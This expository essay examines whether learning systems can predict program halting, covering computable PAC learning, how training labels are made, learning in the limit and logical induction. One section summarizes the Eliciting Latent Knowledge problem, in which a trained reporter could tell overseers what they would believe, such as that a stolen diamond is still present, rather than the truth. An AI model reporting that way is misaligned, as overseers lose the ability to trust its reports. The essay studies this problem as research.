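Stephan and Zeugmann proved that without the rule against decreasing limits, no learner can handle the class, even one that may switch forever between different programs for the same function. Without the rule, a candidate might lack a limit for just one program, and if that program never halts, none of the tests would expose the fault. Candidates that may never finish are also a problem for learning computable functions in general. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, found that input-output examples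 are not enough to learn all computable functions in the limit, but can be enough when combined with approximate information about running times.

Lathrop's learner is given true halting labels and finds a function that approximates them. Blum and Blum's learner is instead given labels from a decidable approximation to halting. It identifies that approximation exactly, so running it longer brings it no closer to halting itself.

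### A learner that must always finish

Lathrop's learner may run forever if a label is wrong, but network training stops whatever the labels are, because the software adjusts the weights a set number of times. *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) began the study of *computable PAC learning*, which requires both the learner and its predictors to be algorithms. The paper showed that a finite VC dimension is no longer enough for learnability under this requirement.

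One of their examples contains a function for each program i. The function outputs 1 on input 2i, and also on 2i + 1 if program i halts on its own number. It outputs 0 on all other inputs. Each function is trivial to compute, since it outputs 1 on at most two inputs. But a learner that has seen only the input 2i cannot always tell which function to return, because that depends on whether program i halts. The difficulty disappears if the learner may return a function from outside the class, such as one that outputs 1 only on the inputs labelled 1 in the sample. Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked in *Open Problem* (2021) whether this freedom is always enough when the VC dimension is finite.

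Sterkenburg proved that it is not, and his counterexample is the class of time limits that Lathrop's learner uses. The two results differ in what the learner may assume about the labels. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) describe the two usual versions in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*. In *realizable* learning, the class contains functions with error arbitrarily close to 0. True halting labels meet this condition, because the error of a time limit shrinks towards 0 as the limit grows. In *agnostic* learning, the labels may be wrong, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best function in the class. Sterkenburg's proof uses the fact that an agnostic learner has to finish on every sample, including samples with impossible labels.

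Suppose a learner always finishes and needs m examples. For any group of 2m programs, an algorithm can test the learner on every possible labelling and find a labelling g on which it does badly. When the learner is trained on m examples drawn at random from the group and labelled by g, its predictor has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. It is possible to write 2m different programs that each run this search on the group they form, then halt if g labels them "halts" and loop forever if not. Each program can obtain the texts of the others through a version of the trick that gives a program its own text. The labels in g are then the true halting answers for these programs, and checking whether each program halts within a long enough time limit gives the same labels, so the learner fails on a function in the class.

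The labels that defeat the learner in this proof are correct, so the result applies to network training even without noisy data. For any computable training recipe that always finishes, with its random numbers fixed in advance, and any sample size m, there is a source of 2m correctly labelled programs on which the recipe misses the target of 1% error with 95% confidence. No such recipe can therefore match Lathrop's guarantee for every source. The proof does not apply to his learner, because a program that tried the learner on every labelling would run forever on the first one that marks a non-halting program "halts".

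Programs from such a source are nothing like ordinary code. With m = 299, each program would have to go through 598^299 possible samples, an 831-digit number, for each labelling. A recipe that fails on these programs can still do very well on the ones people write, but that success would have to come from the recipe and that code, because no general theorem about halting guarantees it.

In *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024) argue that failures of this kind are artificial. They prove that if a natural class is PAC learnable and an algorithm can list it, then a computable learner can learn it. They call a class natural if it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, such as how one numbers programs or proofs. The division of a plane by a straight line is an example. Formally, they give every algorithm access to an oracle and ask what remains true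 for all sufficiently powerful oracles. The result is reassuring for many everyday classification problems but not for halting, because it excludes classes defined by the running times of numbered programs. Stephan and Zeugmann, by contrast, call Blum and Blum's class natural because its definition does not refer to itself.

This theory still applies if the predictor can answer "unknown". In *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) extended the conditions for computable learnability to any finite number of labels.

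### Letting the learner choose its sample size

Sterkenburg's argument fixes the number of examples, m, before the learner sees any data. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, instead lets the learner request more examples. His learner works for every computable yes-or-no function, which includes all decidable proxies for halting but not halting itself.

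The learner lists all programs h₁, h₂, h₃, … and returns the first to pass a test. Program hᵢ passes if it gives the right answer on m(i) examples, where m(i) is (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6))/ε, rounded up. Later programs are tested on more examples because a bad program is more likely to pass by luck when there are more candidates. For 1% error (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the first program needs 350 examples and the millionth needs 3,113. Some programs never finish, so the learner has to run all the tests in parallel.

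If the right program comes early in the list but runs slowly, the learner moves on to later candidates before it finishes, and these need more examples. With an oracle for halting, the learner could skip the programs that never finish and wait for the rest. The number of examples would then have a bound that depends only on the target function, ε and δ. Soloveichik proved that no computable learner of this universal kind has such a bound. For every such learner there is a computable target such that, for any number of examples, some source makes the learner request more than that number with high probability. The undecidability of halting therefore increases the number of examples this learner needs, whereas it increases the running time of Lathrop's learner.

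*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a class of functions is PAC learnable. For each program, Caro constructs a class that is PAC learnable exactly if the program halts. Deciding which classes are learnable is a different problem from learning to predict halting, so the result does not affect Lathrop's theorem about the halting problem.

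## The view that a network learns the procedure that made its labels

Lathrop's guarantee depends on correct labels, and no algorithm can supply them for every program. The labels in a real training set therefore come from a procedure that someone was able to carry out. Those labels are the learner's only information about halting, so the better it learns, the closer it should come to the function that procedure computes, including its mistakes. On this view, the first step in finding out what a network has learned is to find out how its labels were made.

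### What the labels mean

The simplest labelling procedure runs each program for T steps and records "halts" if it has stopped and "does not halt" otherwise. These labels record time-bounded halting, so as labels for halting itself they are wrong only for programs that stop after step T.

A proof tool looks for a proof that a program halts or that it runs forever, and stops when it reaches its time limit. If the tool never accepts a faulty proof, all its labels are true. Programs for which it finds no proof get no label, so whoever assembles the data has to drop them or allow a third answer. For example, according to *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), tools in SV-COMP, a software-verification contest, can answer that a program terminates on all inputs, that it runs forever on some input, or "unknown".

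Labels from such sources cover only programs whose behaviour someone has already settled. *CWM* (2025) includes a test made from 230 such programs, half of which terminate. The paper introduced a language model trained partly on step-by-step records of running code, but those records could not have supplied the test's labels, because a finite run never shows that a program will not stop.

Human judgement also defines a function, which maps each program to the label a particular person would give it with a set amount of time and a set of tools. A judge can see at once that the plain loop runs forever and that a countdown from a huge number will stop. But judges also misread code, so they can label a program that halts as running forever, or the reverse.

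A generator chooses the label first and then writes a program to fit it. It might build halting programs from loops with a fixed number of repetitions, and non-halting ones from loops whose exit condition can never hold. The labels are correct by construction and take almost no computation to produce. However, a network can predict every label correctly by detecting which construction method produced the program.

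In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that fast generators in general have this weakness on NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable certificates. A generator's random choices are a certificate for the label, because anyone can rerun the generator with those choices and get the same example and label. Both "yes" and "no" answers therefore have short certificates on the examples that the generator can produce. Under the standard assumption that NP ≠ coNP, this makes the sampled problem strictly easier than the original.

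For halting, a similar argument needs no unproved assumption. Suppose a generator always labels correctly and can produce every program, given the right random choices. We could then decide whether any program p halts by trying all sequences of choices until the generator produced p, and reading its label. Since halting is undecidable, every generator with correct labels must miss some programs. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, we could store their correct labels in a table and again decide halting. A sound proof tool must likewise leave infinitely many programs undecided, however much computation it is allowed.

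Yehuda and colleagues also trained a network to judge whether the results of one database query always include the results of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then turned each pair into 100 by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. The network scored 94.2% on new data made in the same way. It did worse on the complete set of 537 million pairs of one small size, where answering "no" every time would have scored over 90%. It did worse still on 250,000 larger pairs that the prover had labelled directly.

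The network in this experiment had learned some regularity that the data generation left behind, rather than query containment or the prover's method. A network therefore may not learn the procedure that made its labels. Training rewards any function that agrees with the labels on the kind of programs in the data, and the function that the procedure computes is only one of these.

### A perfect score with sixty errors

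Suppose that of 1,000 programs, 700 halt before the time limit, 60 halt later and 240 never halt. Running each program up to the limit gives 700 "halts" labels and 300 "does not halt" labels. A network that learns time-bounded halting perfectly scores 100% on held-out programs labeled with the same limit, but it is right about whether a program ever halts for 940 of the 1,000, or 94%. All 60 errors are "does not halt" answers, so one in five of those 300 answers is wrong.

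A test that uses the same labels cannot reveal this gap, because those labels contain the same errors. A network that gave the true answer for all 1,000 programs would score only 94%, so a developer would discard it in favour of the network that reproduces the errors.

A longer time limit at test time reveals some of the errors. If the developer reruns the 300 programs for ten times as long and 40 of them stop, the developer has found 40 errors and knows that the true accuracy is at most 96%. The developer still cannot distinguish the other 20 late halters from the 240 programs that never halt.

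Labels from a proof tool have a different gap because they leave out the programs the tool cannot decide. Suppose a tool proves that 690 of the 760 halting programs halt and that 150 of the 240 others do not, and the developer drops the remaining 160. All 840 labels are true, and a network can score 100% on held-out programs from this set. If it is right about all 840 labeled programs but only half of the dropped ones, its accuracy on the full 1,000 is 92%.

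Dropping the programs that the tool could not settle also changes the proportion that halt. Halting programs make up 82% of the labelled data but only 44% of the 160 dropped programs. A network that leans towards "halts" in uncertain cases would score well in tests on the labelled data but badly on those 160. Predictions would be most useful for these programs, since the tool already handles the rest.

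### Halting within forty steps

*Predicting the Halting Problem with Machine Learning* (Ong, 2018), a project from a Wolfram summer camp for high-school students, is a small, clear example of time-limit labels. Its programs are expressions in the SK combinator calculus, a complete programming language with two rules. K followed by x and y becomes x, and S followed by x, y and z becomes x(z)(y(z)). An expression halts when applying the rules no longer changes it.

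Ong generated 2,000 random expressions at each of ten sizes, from 5 to 50 symbols, and ran each for up to 40 steps. Most halted, so Ong discarded enough of those to balance the two labels. A classifier that read the expressions as text reached 75.5% accuracy on a new balanced test set. Another, given a picture of the first five steps of the run, reached 87.7%, but the picture already shows the answer for expressions that halt within five steps. Neither classifier was a neural network, but the meaning of the labels doesn't depend on the type of classifier trained on them.

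As Ong points out, the classifiers predict whether an expression halts within 40 steps. In samples of 1,000 expressions, the number that had halted levelled off at around step 30, so perhaps few of the rest ever halt, though Ong assumed this without proving it. The test labels came from the same 40-step limit, so the two accuracy figures are not evidence about expressions that halt later.

On unbalanced data, a network can score well above 50% by giving the same answer almost every time. *Analysing cyclic tag systems with machine learning, part 1* describes a small neural network trained on programs in another minimal language, about 70% of which had halted. It scored 70.5% on 675 test programs by answering "halts" almost every time, with 197 false "halts" answers and only 2 false "does not halt" answers. On Ong's balanced data, that habit would score about 50%, so the 75.5% reflects something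 real about the expressions, though only about their behaviour over 40 steps.

### What correct labels leave open

Even correct labels would not fully remove the difficulty. Let T₀ be the number of steps taken by the slowest halting program in a correctly labeled training set. For every T of at least T₀, the function "halts within T steps" gives the right label for every program in the set. More data can raise T₀, but no finite set of correct labels can distinguish halting from all of its time-bounded versions. Those versions also differ from one another, since limits of a million and a billion steps give opposite answers for every program that halts between them.

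When the labels come from a time limit, the true halting function fits them worse than a time-limited function can. In the 1,000-program example, a function of the form "halts within T steps" fits every label only if T lies between the slowest of the 700 early halters and the quickest of the 60 late ones. The true halting function disagrees with the labels of the 60 late halters, so it has a higher loss.

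When many functions fit the labels, a learner needs some preference among them. A preference for simplicity cannot make it learn halting, because a trained predictor is a program that always answers, and no such program computes halting. The learner can only choose among decidable proxies, such as whether a program stops within T steps, even though halting is simpler to define because its definition does not mention a particular T.

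The time limit chosen by a learner that favors simple procedures would depend on how simplicity is measured. If simple means short, some enormous limits qualify, since 10^(10^10) takes only a few characters to write. A predictor with that limit would be right about practically every program anyone has written, but it could not finish checking a plain infinite loop in the lifetime of the universe unless it could also detect repetition. If running time counts as well, the learner would favor small limits, or cues that can be found without running the program, such as a loop with no exit. A neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic would have to rely on such cues even to approximate labels made with a long time limit.

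### Can a network outdo its labels?

Relying on cues could sometimes make a network more accurate than the procedure that labelled its training data. For example, a machine that does a billion subtractions a second can count down from about 3.6 trillion in an hour. With a one-hour time limit, the labelling procedure records "halts" for countdowns from smaller numbers and "does not halt" for countdowns from larger ones, although all of them halt. A training set that contains only small countdowns fits both "countdowns halt" and "countdowns from less than 3.6 trillion halt". The first rule is simpler, and it is true, so a network that learned it would also be right about the large countdowns. If the training set contains many large countdowns, however, the network learns the threshold from their false labels.

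Experiments on other tasks suggest that a network is more likely to learn the errors in its labels when they are easy to predict. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models, called students, on labels made by weaker ones. In one experiment on science questions, the student was a simple classifier that could reproduce its labeller's mistakes exactly, and it did little better than the labeller. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. In another experiment, they added the weaker model's label to the text of every question. The students then closed about 0.2% of the performance gap between the weak labeller and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

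Time-limit errors fall on slow programs rather than at random. Whether a network copies these errors depends on whether it can recognise which programs are slow. If programs that halt after the limit contain large numbers or deeply nested loops, the network can learn to call such programs non-halting. If they look like programs that halt quickly, it will probably call both kinds "halts" and so be more accurate than its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also found that larger student models copied fewer of their labellers' errors, but it warns that future models may be much better at imitating the people who label their data.

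Labels from proof tools are true, but the hard cases are missing from the data, which is a separate problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a language model given labelled third-grade questions did almost as well on college questions as one given labelled college questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that accuracy generally rose when training included harder examples, although large models trained on easy ones often did well. The models in both studies had already learned from a great deal of text. Training on the labels may mainly have brought out abilities they already had, which a network starting from random weights would lack.

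One could ask for a stricter guarantee for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Suppose the labels come from a function that some transformer of known size computes, and a learner fits the labels of all inputs up to length N. The guarantee would be an N large enough to ensure that the learner is also right about longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute such an N from the transformer's size, even for two layers, if the numbers inside the network may become more precise as inputs get longer. With such an N, one could test whether two transformers compute the same function by comparing them on every input up to that length. The paper showed that this question is undecidable, because transformers can encode whole-number equations, which no algorithm can solve in general.

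They found that with fixed precision, as on real hardware, an N exponential in the transformer's size is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all inputs up to a certain length agree on all inputs. But no transformer that always answers computes halting. Labels that meet these theorems' condition at every input length therefore express a decidable proxy for halting, and a network that generalises perfectly from them follows that proxy, including its errors, on longer programs.

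### Reporting the truth or the labeller's belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same choice where the labeller is a person. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. The developers train a second network, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label the answers in cases they understand.

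Two different reporters fit those labels. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Where people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and so have the same loss. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there. If people have mislabelled even a few training cases in a predictable way, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes. Similarly, a network trained on labels made with a one-hour time limit might predict either whether the program halts or whether the labeller would have seen it halt.

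Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity might work, because a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator only has to convert the predictor's concepts into ours. However, this conversion can become more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. They are more hopeful about a penalty on computation time, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they found no version that was sure to succeed.

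A later proposal, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video. For halting, the simulator of a time limit is compact because it needs only an interpreter and a number, so a complexity penalty alone would not exclude it.

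They also consider having the person who operates the vault provide the labels, since someone who has just tampered with the camera knows about it. Similarly, a programmer who writes a countdown from a quadrillion can label it "halts" without running it. Christiano and colleagues object that the reporter could learn to simulate a better-informed person, and would still fail on tampering that nobody understands. A network trained on halting labels could likewise fail on a program that halts for a reason no labeller knows.

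The comparison is limited because, in the vault example, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor already contains the information that the diamond is gone. The only problem is getting that information reported truthfully. A network that predicts halting may contain no information about whether a hard program halts. Even a perfect method for extracting a network's information would leave such cases unresolved, and every network has some because it is computable.

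### What running a program can refute

One reply is that halting gives a learner no useful feedback. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, ranks learning problems by the quality of their feedback. At Level 0, competing hypotheses produce identical observations, so no amount of data helps. At Level 4, a checker can immediately confirm or reject every answer. Zhao gives the halting problem as a standard example of Level 0.

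That placement seems too pessimistic. If a predictor answers "does not halt" and the program then stops, the predictor is wrong. Every rule of the form "halts within T steps" makes this error on some programs. Someone who ran all programs in parallel would eventually see one stop after step T and could then reject that rule for good. This is closer to Zhao's Level 3, where evidence eventually refutes wrong hypotheses but never confirms the right one. Zhao also compares Level 3 with semi-decidability, and halting is semi-decidable.

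Level 3 does not quite fit either. If a predictor wrongly answers "halts", running the program will never refute the answer, because the program never stops. A proof of non-halting could refute it, so training on a proof checker's output would add evidence about non-halting programs, but only those with a proof the checker accepts. Level 0 fairly describes the non-halting programs without such a proof.

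Zhao does not think the ranking rules out useful predictions, and describes termination as "practically learnable with high accuracy" for the programs people write. The labels can also keep improving as the time limit is raised, because a run can show that a program halts but not that it never will. Each longer run may correct some false "does not halt" labels to "halts", and those corrections will never need reversing.

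### Knowing what halting means

People understand what it means for a program to halt, although they cannot decide halting for every program. They can state the definition, follow the diagonal argument and recognise that a countdown from a quadrillion will stop. Representing a function's definition is therefore different from matching its answers. A network could give correct labels without representing the definition, as a large lookup table does, or it could represent the definition and still have no answer for a particular program.

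In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that aliens give Earth a sealed box and claim that it solves the halting problem. Scientists test the box in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the claim. Their results would also fit a box that only checks whether programs halt within some very large time limit, yet the scientists understand the difference between the two claims. Replying to Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that if our reasoning about a system is computable, it remains computable even when we think the system is uncomputable. For example, a program can check every line of the proof that halting is undecidable. So being computable does not prevent a network from representing what halting means.

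Whether a network could learn the definition from labels alone is a separate question. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem about *assertions*, statements that two expressions have the same value in a given context. For example, a programmer might set x to 3 and then assert in a test that x equals 3. The paper examines whether an idealised learner that can check the truth of any such assertion could recover enough of the language's meaning to tell which expressions are equal.

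A learner can represent what expressions mean if each expression keeps the same value in every context where it is valid. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the given expression. The search always ends, because it reaches the expression itself if nothing earlier matches. Two expressions with the same value lead to the same string, so that string's position in the order can stand for their meaning.

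The method fails when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small languages, each with a hidden constant M that is either a whole number or infinity. A function in the language returns "true" if a number n, set by the context, is less than M, and "false" otherwise. If M is infinite, the function always returns "true". Suppose the learner asks about finitely many values of n, the largest being 1,000, and gets "true" each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the function returns "false" for every n from 1,001 upwards. The learner must settle on a representation after finitely many questions, so it cannot tell an infinite M from a large enough finite one.

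Time-bounded halting is related to halting in the same way, with T playing the role of M. The obstacle in the proof is the finite number of questions, not the difficulty of computing the answers, since every language in the family is easy to compute once M is known. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known maximum, a binary search finds all the learner needs to know about M with few questions. They require exact success and leave approximate understanding for later work. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested trained language models instead of an ideal learner and found that their ability to recover meaning dropped substantially when an expression's value could depend on its context.

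These results apply to a learner that is given only labels. People instead learn the concept of halting by being told that a program halts if it stops after some finite number of steps. This definition rules out every fixed limit on the number of steps, which no finite set of labels can do. A language model has usually been trained on text containing the definition, and many proofs that use it, before it is trained on labels. It may therefore represent halting correctly and still learn to output the label that the labelling procedure would have recorded.

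Testing whether a network has learned the time limit does not require an oracle. If a loop that does nothing for T steps is added to the start of a program that stops quickly, the new program still halts, but the labelling procedure would record "does not halt". A network that has learned the limit should change its answer, while one that follows the definition should not. An unchanged answer does not show that the network follows the definition, however, because a network that ignores the added loop would also keep its answer.

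## The view that revisable predictions can converge to the truth

If a labeller's time limit grows without bound, every program eventually gets the right label and keeps it. A predictor that may revise its answers can end up right about every program, which no predictor limited to one answer per program can do. But no general method can determine when an answer has become final.

### Trial and error

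Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the Journal of Symbolic Logic developed this idea. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam asked what a machine could decide if it could change its answer any finite number of times and only its last answer had to be correct, even if nobody could tell which answer was the last. He called such methods "empirical". Someone who always trusts the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes about a given input, but can never be sure that the mistakes are over. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold studied algorithms that never stop guessing and only have to be correct in the limit. The two definitions cover the same questions, since a machine that has no new answer can repeat its last one.

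A very simple rule converges to the right answer about whether a program halts. The *waiting rule* runs the program, outputs "does not halt" while it is running, and switches to "halts" if it stops, so it changes its answer at most once. It is briefly wrong about the countdown and right about the plain loop from the start. If ZFC is consistent, it is also right about the contradiction search from the start, though nobody could learn from the rule that this answer is final.

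A predictor that eventually settles on the right answer for every program must revise its answer for at least one. A program can run the predictor on the program's own text and stop at the first "does not halt". If that answer never comes, the program runs forever and the predictor is permanently wrong. The predictor must therefore answer "does not halt" at some point. The program then stops and the predictor has to switch to "halts", so the error that self-reference forces here is temporary.

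If an algorithm could compute, for every program, a stage after which the predictor's answer never changes, we could decide halting by running the predictor to that stage and reading off its answer. So no predictor that is eventually right about every program has a computable bound on when its answers stop changing. Under the waiting rule, the last change of answer among programs of a given length comes when the slowest halting one stops, and the busy beaver function gives that time.

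At any stage, the answers for all programs form a decidable function. After t steps, the waiting rule gives the same answers as time-bounded halting with T = t, and these are wrong about infinitely many programs. Each program's answer is eventually right, but the answers are never all right at the same time. In Blum and Blum's learning in the limit, by contrast, the learner settles on one program that computes a whole function. No program computes halting, so only the answers for individual programs can settle.

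### Which questions have an answer in the limit

By the *limit lemma*, some algorithm that revises its predictions can answer a yes-or-no question in the limit if and only if an algorithm with an oracle for halting could decide it. Terwijn (2002), in *Learning and Computing in the Limit*, credits the lemma to the logician Joseph Shoenfield and remarks that Gold was apparently unaware of Shoenfield's earlier work.

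Both directions have short proofs. Suppose first that a sequence of guesses eventually settles. For each stage s, we can write a program that searches for a change of guess after s, and ask the oracle whether that program halts. At the first stage where the oracle's answer is no, the current guess is final. For the other direction, suppose an algorithm uses the oracle. We can replace the oracle with the waiting rule and rerun the algorithm with more and more steps. The original run uses only finitely many oracle answers, and the waiting rule eventually gets all of them right, so the reruns eventually settle on the original result.

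Some questions require revising the answer more than once. To find out whether program a halts and program b does not, we can start with "no", switch to "yes" if a halts, and switch back if b halts. Putnam proved that a fixed maximum number of changes is enough exactly when the question combines semi-decidable questions using "and", "or" and "not". Other problems have no fixed maximum. *Computing in the Limit* (Van der Mude, 2013) gives the example of finding the shortest program that produces a given text, where we may have to replace the best candidate with a shorter one many times.

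Some safety questions are no harder than halting in this respect. To judge whether a program ever issues a forbidden command, one can start with the answer "never", run the program on all inputs in parallel, and change the answer if the command appears. The answer changes at most once, even though the property is undecidable by Rice's theorem. But if the program is unsafe, the answer "never" is wrong until the command appears, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy the program.

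Whether a program halts on *every* input is harder, and no predictor can answer this question for all programs, even in the limit. Van der Mude proved that no process can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, even if it may revise each entry finitely many times. A predictor that was right in the limit could easily be used to build such a list. The same holds for whether a program computes the same function as a given program that always halts.

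Nested limits can give correct answers to questions such as whether a program halts on every input. For a bound N on the inputs, let the provisional answer be "yes" if the program has halted on every input up to N within t steps. As t grows, this answer settles on the truth for inputs up to N. As N then grows, the settled answers converge to the truth for all inputs. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, by Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), shows that finitely many nested limits are enough for any function definable in the language of whole-number arithmetic. But with two limits, the latest answer is a poor guide to the final one, because nobody can tell in general when the answer for a fixed N has settled, and even a settled answer may change at N + 1.

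### Putting a price on halting

The waiting rule eventually gives the right answer, but its answers are uninformative until then. A countdown from a quadrillion takes about 12 days at a billion subtractions a second, and until it finishes, the rule gives the same answer for the countdown as for the plain loop. A programmer would recognise the pattern at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable process that also learns such patterns and expresses its uncertainty as probabilities.

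The process works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement, such as "program p halts", has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the market sets a price for each share, and a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A theorem prover gradually releases proved statements. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, with a proof of at most n characters.

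Each trader is a program that writes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders may depend on current and past prices. We value the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the released theorems still allow. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the market always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks a limited sum until the theorem prover confirms the statement, and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

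Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists, by constructing one:

1. On day n, combine the first n traders on a list of all polynomial-time traders into one large trader. Give each of them limited budgets, and give traders further down the list less weight.
2. Search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.
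3. Publish those prices and repeat the next day with one more trader.

The combined trader cannot exploit the market, because its total gain never reaches a dollar. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can. For the search in step 2 to succeed, a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no price at which it neither buys nor sells.

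### What the market learns about halting

Three of the theorems concern halting. Each is about a sequence of programs that some polynomial-time algorithm can write out, one per day, though the programs themselves may be extremely slow.

- If every program in the sequence halts, the price on day n of "program n halts" approaches $1 as n grows.
- If the axioms prove of each program that it never halts, that price approaches 0.
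- If none of the programs halts, whether or not the axioms can prove it, then for any computable function f the price on day n of "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0.

The first result holds because errors would be profitable. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait until the theorem prover confirmed that the program had stopped, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and start again. It would never have more than a dollar at risk, so it would exploit the market.

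The first result alone is easy to achieve, because a market could price every halting statement at $1. To achieve the second result as well, the market must separate patterns of halting from patterns of provable non-halting. When the axioms settle every case but no efficient method can pick out a subsequence with a different halting rate, the price approaches the overall rate. If 70% of such programs halt, the price approaches 70 cents.

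The theorems give different kinds of answer for the three test programs. The countdown halts, so the price of "it halts" approaches $1. In a series of countdowns from 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the nth countdown takes about 10^n steps, yet its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The plain loop provably never halts, so the price of "it halts" approaches $0.

For the contradiction search, suppose that the theorem prover uses ZFC and that ZFC is consistent. The price of "the search halts" then settles above 0, so the market always leaves some probability that a contradiction exists. If the price approached 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. This trader would never spend more than a dollar in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares. ZFC cannot prove that the search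 runs forever, so there would be no limit on what those shares might be worth. By the third theorem, however, the price of "the search halts within 10^n steps" does approach 0, and the same holds for any other computable time limit.

A logical inductor is therefore not correct in the limit for every program, although the far cruder waiting rule is. Reading any price below 50 cents as "does not halt" would not help, because no theorem guarantees that the price for the contradiction search settles below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable process, whatever its design, can both become fully consistent in the limit and come to accept every true generalisation after seeing all its instances. "The search has not stopped after t steps, for any t" is such a generalisation. The waiting rule can accept it because the rule applies only to questions about halting, and its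 answers do not have to be consistent with the rest of mathematics.

One can also add the assumption "ZFC is consistent" to the axioms. The market's prices conditional on this assumption form a logical inductor for the stronger axioms, and the price of "the search halts" approaches 0. If the stronger axioms are consistent, the same difficulty arises for a program that searches those axioms for a contradiction.

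A program can also be written to do the opposite of what the market predicts. For each n, let program n compute the market's own price on day n for "program n halts", then stop if the price is below 50 cents and loop forever otherwise. A price near zero or a dollar would be badly wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for statements of this kind the price on day n approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. Treating a price of 50 cents or more as "halts" and a lower price as "loops forever" still gives the wrong answer every time. On later days, the theorem prover can work out what the day-n price was, and the market's price for the statement is corrected.

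None of these results limits how long a price can take to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, or above any other chosen level short of a dollar. They also showed that if someone replaced all the prices on day 23 with zeros, the market would still be a logical inductor. The guarantee concerns the long run, so it allows any finite number of days with bad prices.

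### What carries over to neural networks

A network with frozen weights and a fixed amount of computation gives one answer per program, so allowing it to revise its answers doesn't help.

Continued training can revise a network's answers, but a network of fixed size still cannot end up right about every program. With a fixed number of weights and a fixed number of bits for each, the network has only finitely many possible settings, so if training never ends, at least one setting must recur infinitely often. If the answers about every program eventually settle, they must settle on the ones this setting gives. The final answers are therefore those of a single ordinary network, which is wrong about its contrary program.

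A growing network can escape this argument. Suppose that at stage k, developers run each of the first k programs on some list for k steps, label each by whether it has halted, and train a network large enough to fit all k labels exactly. Every program eventually gets the right label and keeps it, so the network's answers converge to the truth. But this convergence comes entirely from the labels and the exact fit, so a lookup table would converge just as well. A network might make better guesses than a table about programs that are still running, but convergence does not guarantee it.

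A language model with frozen weights could also produce a sequence of predictions by reasoning for longer. It could simulate a program step by step, report "does not halt" for now, and revise the answer if the program stops. To do this for every program, it needs external memory that can grow. With a fixed amount of memory and its random numbers fixed in advance, the model would eventually return to an earlier state and loop, and an observer could then read off its final answer. If that answer were always correct, the observer could decide halting, which is impossible.

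Users also have to act on an answer at some point. If a computable rule always stops the model eventually and takes its latest answer, the model and the rule together form a predictor that answers once, so the diagonal argument applies to it.

Garrabrant and colleagues, who invented logical induction, write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and call their running time "abysmal". The construction tries lists of prices one by one and checks each against every combination of truth values for the statements. For 100 statements, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. The researchers hope the method will inspire usable algorithms, as earlier idealised theories of prediction did.

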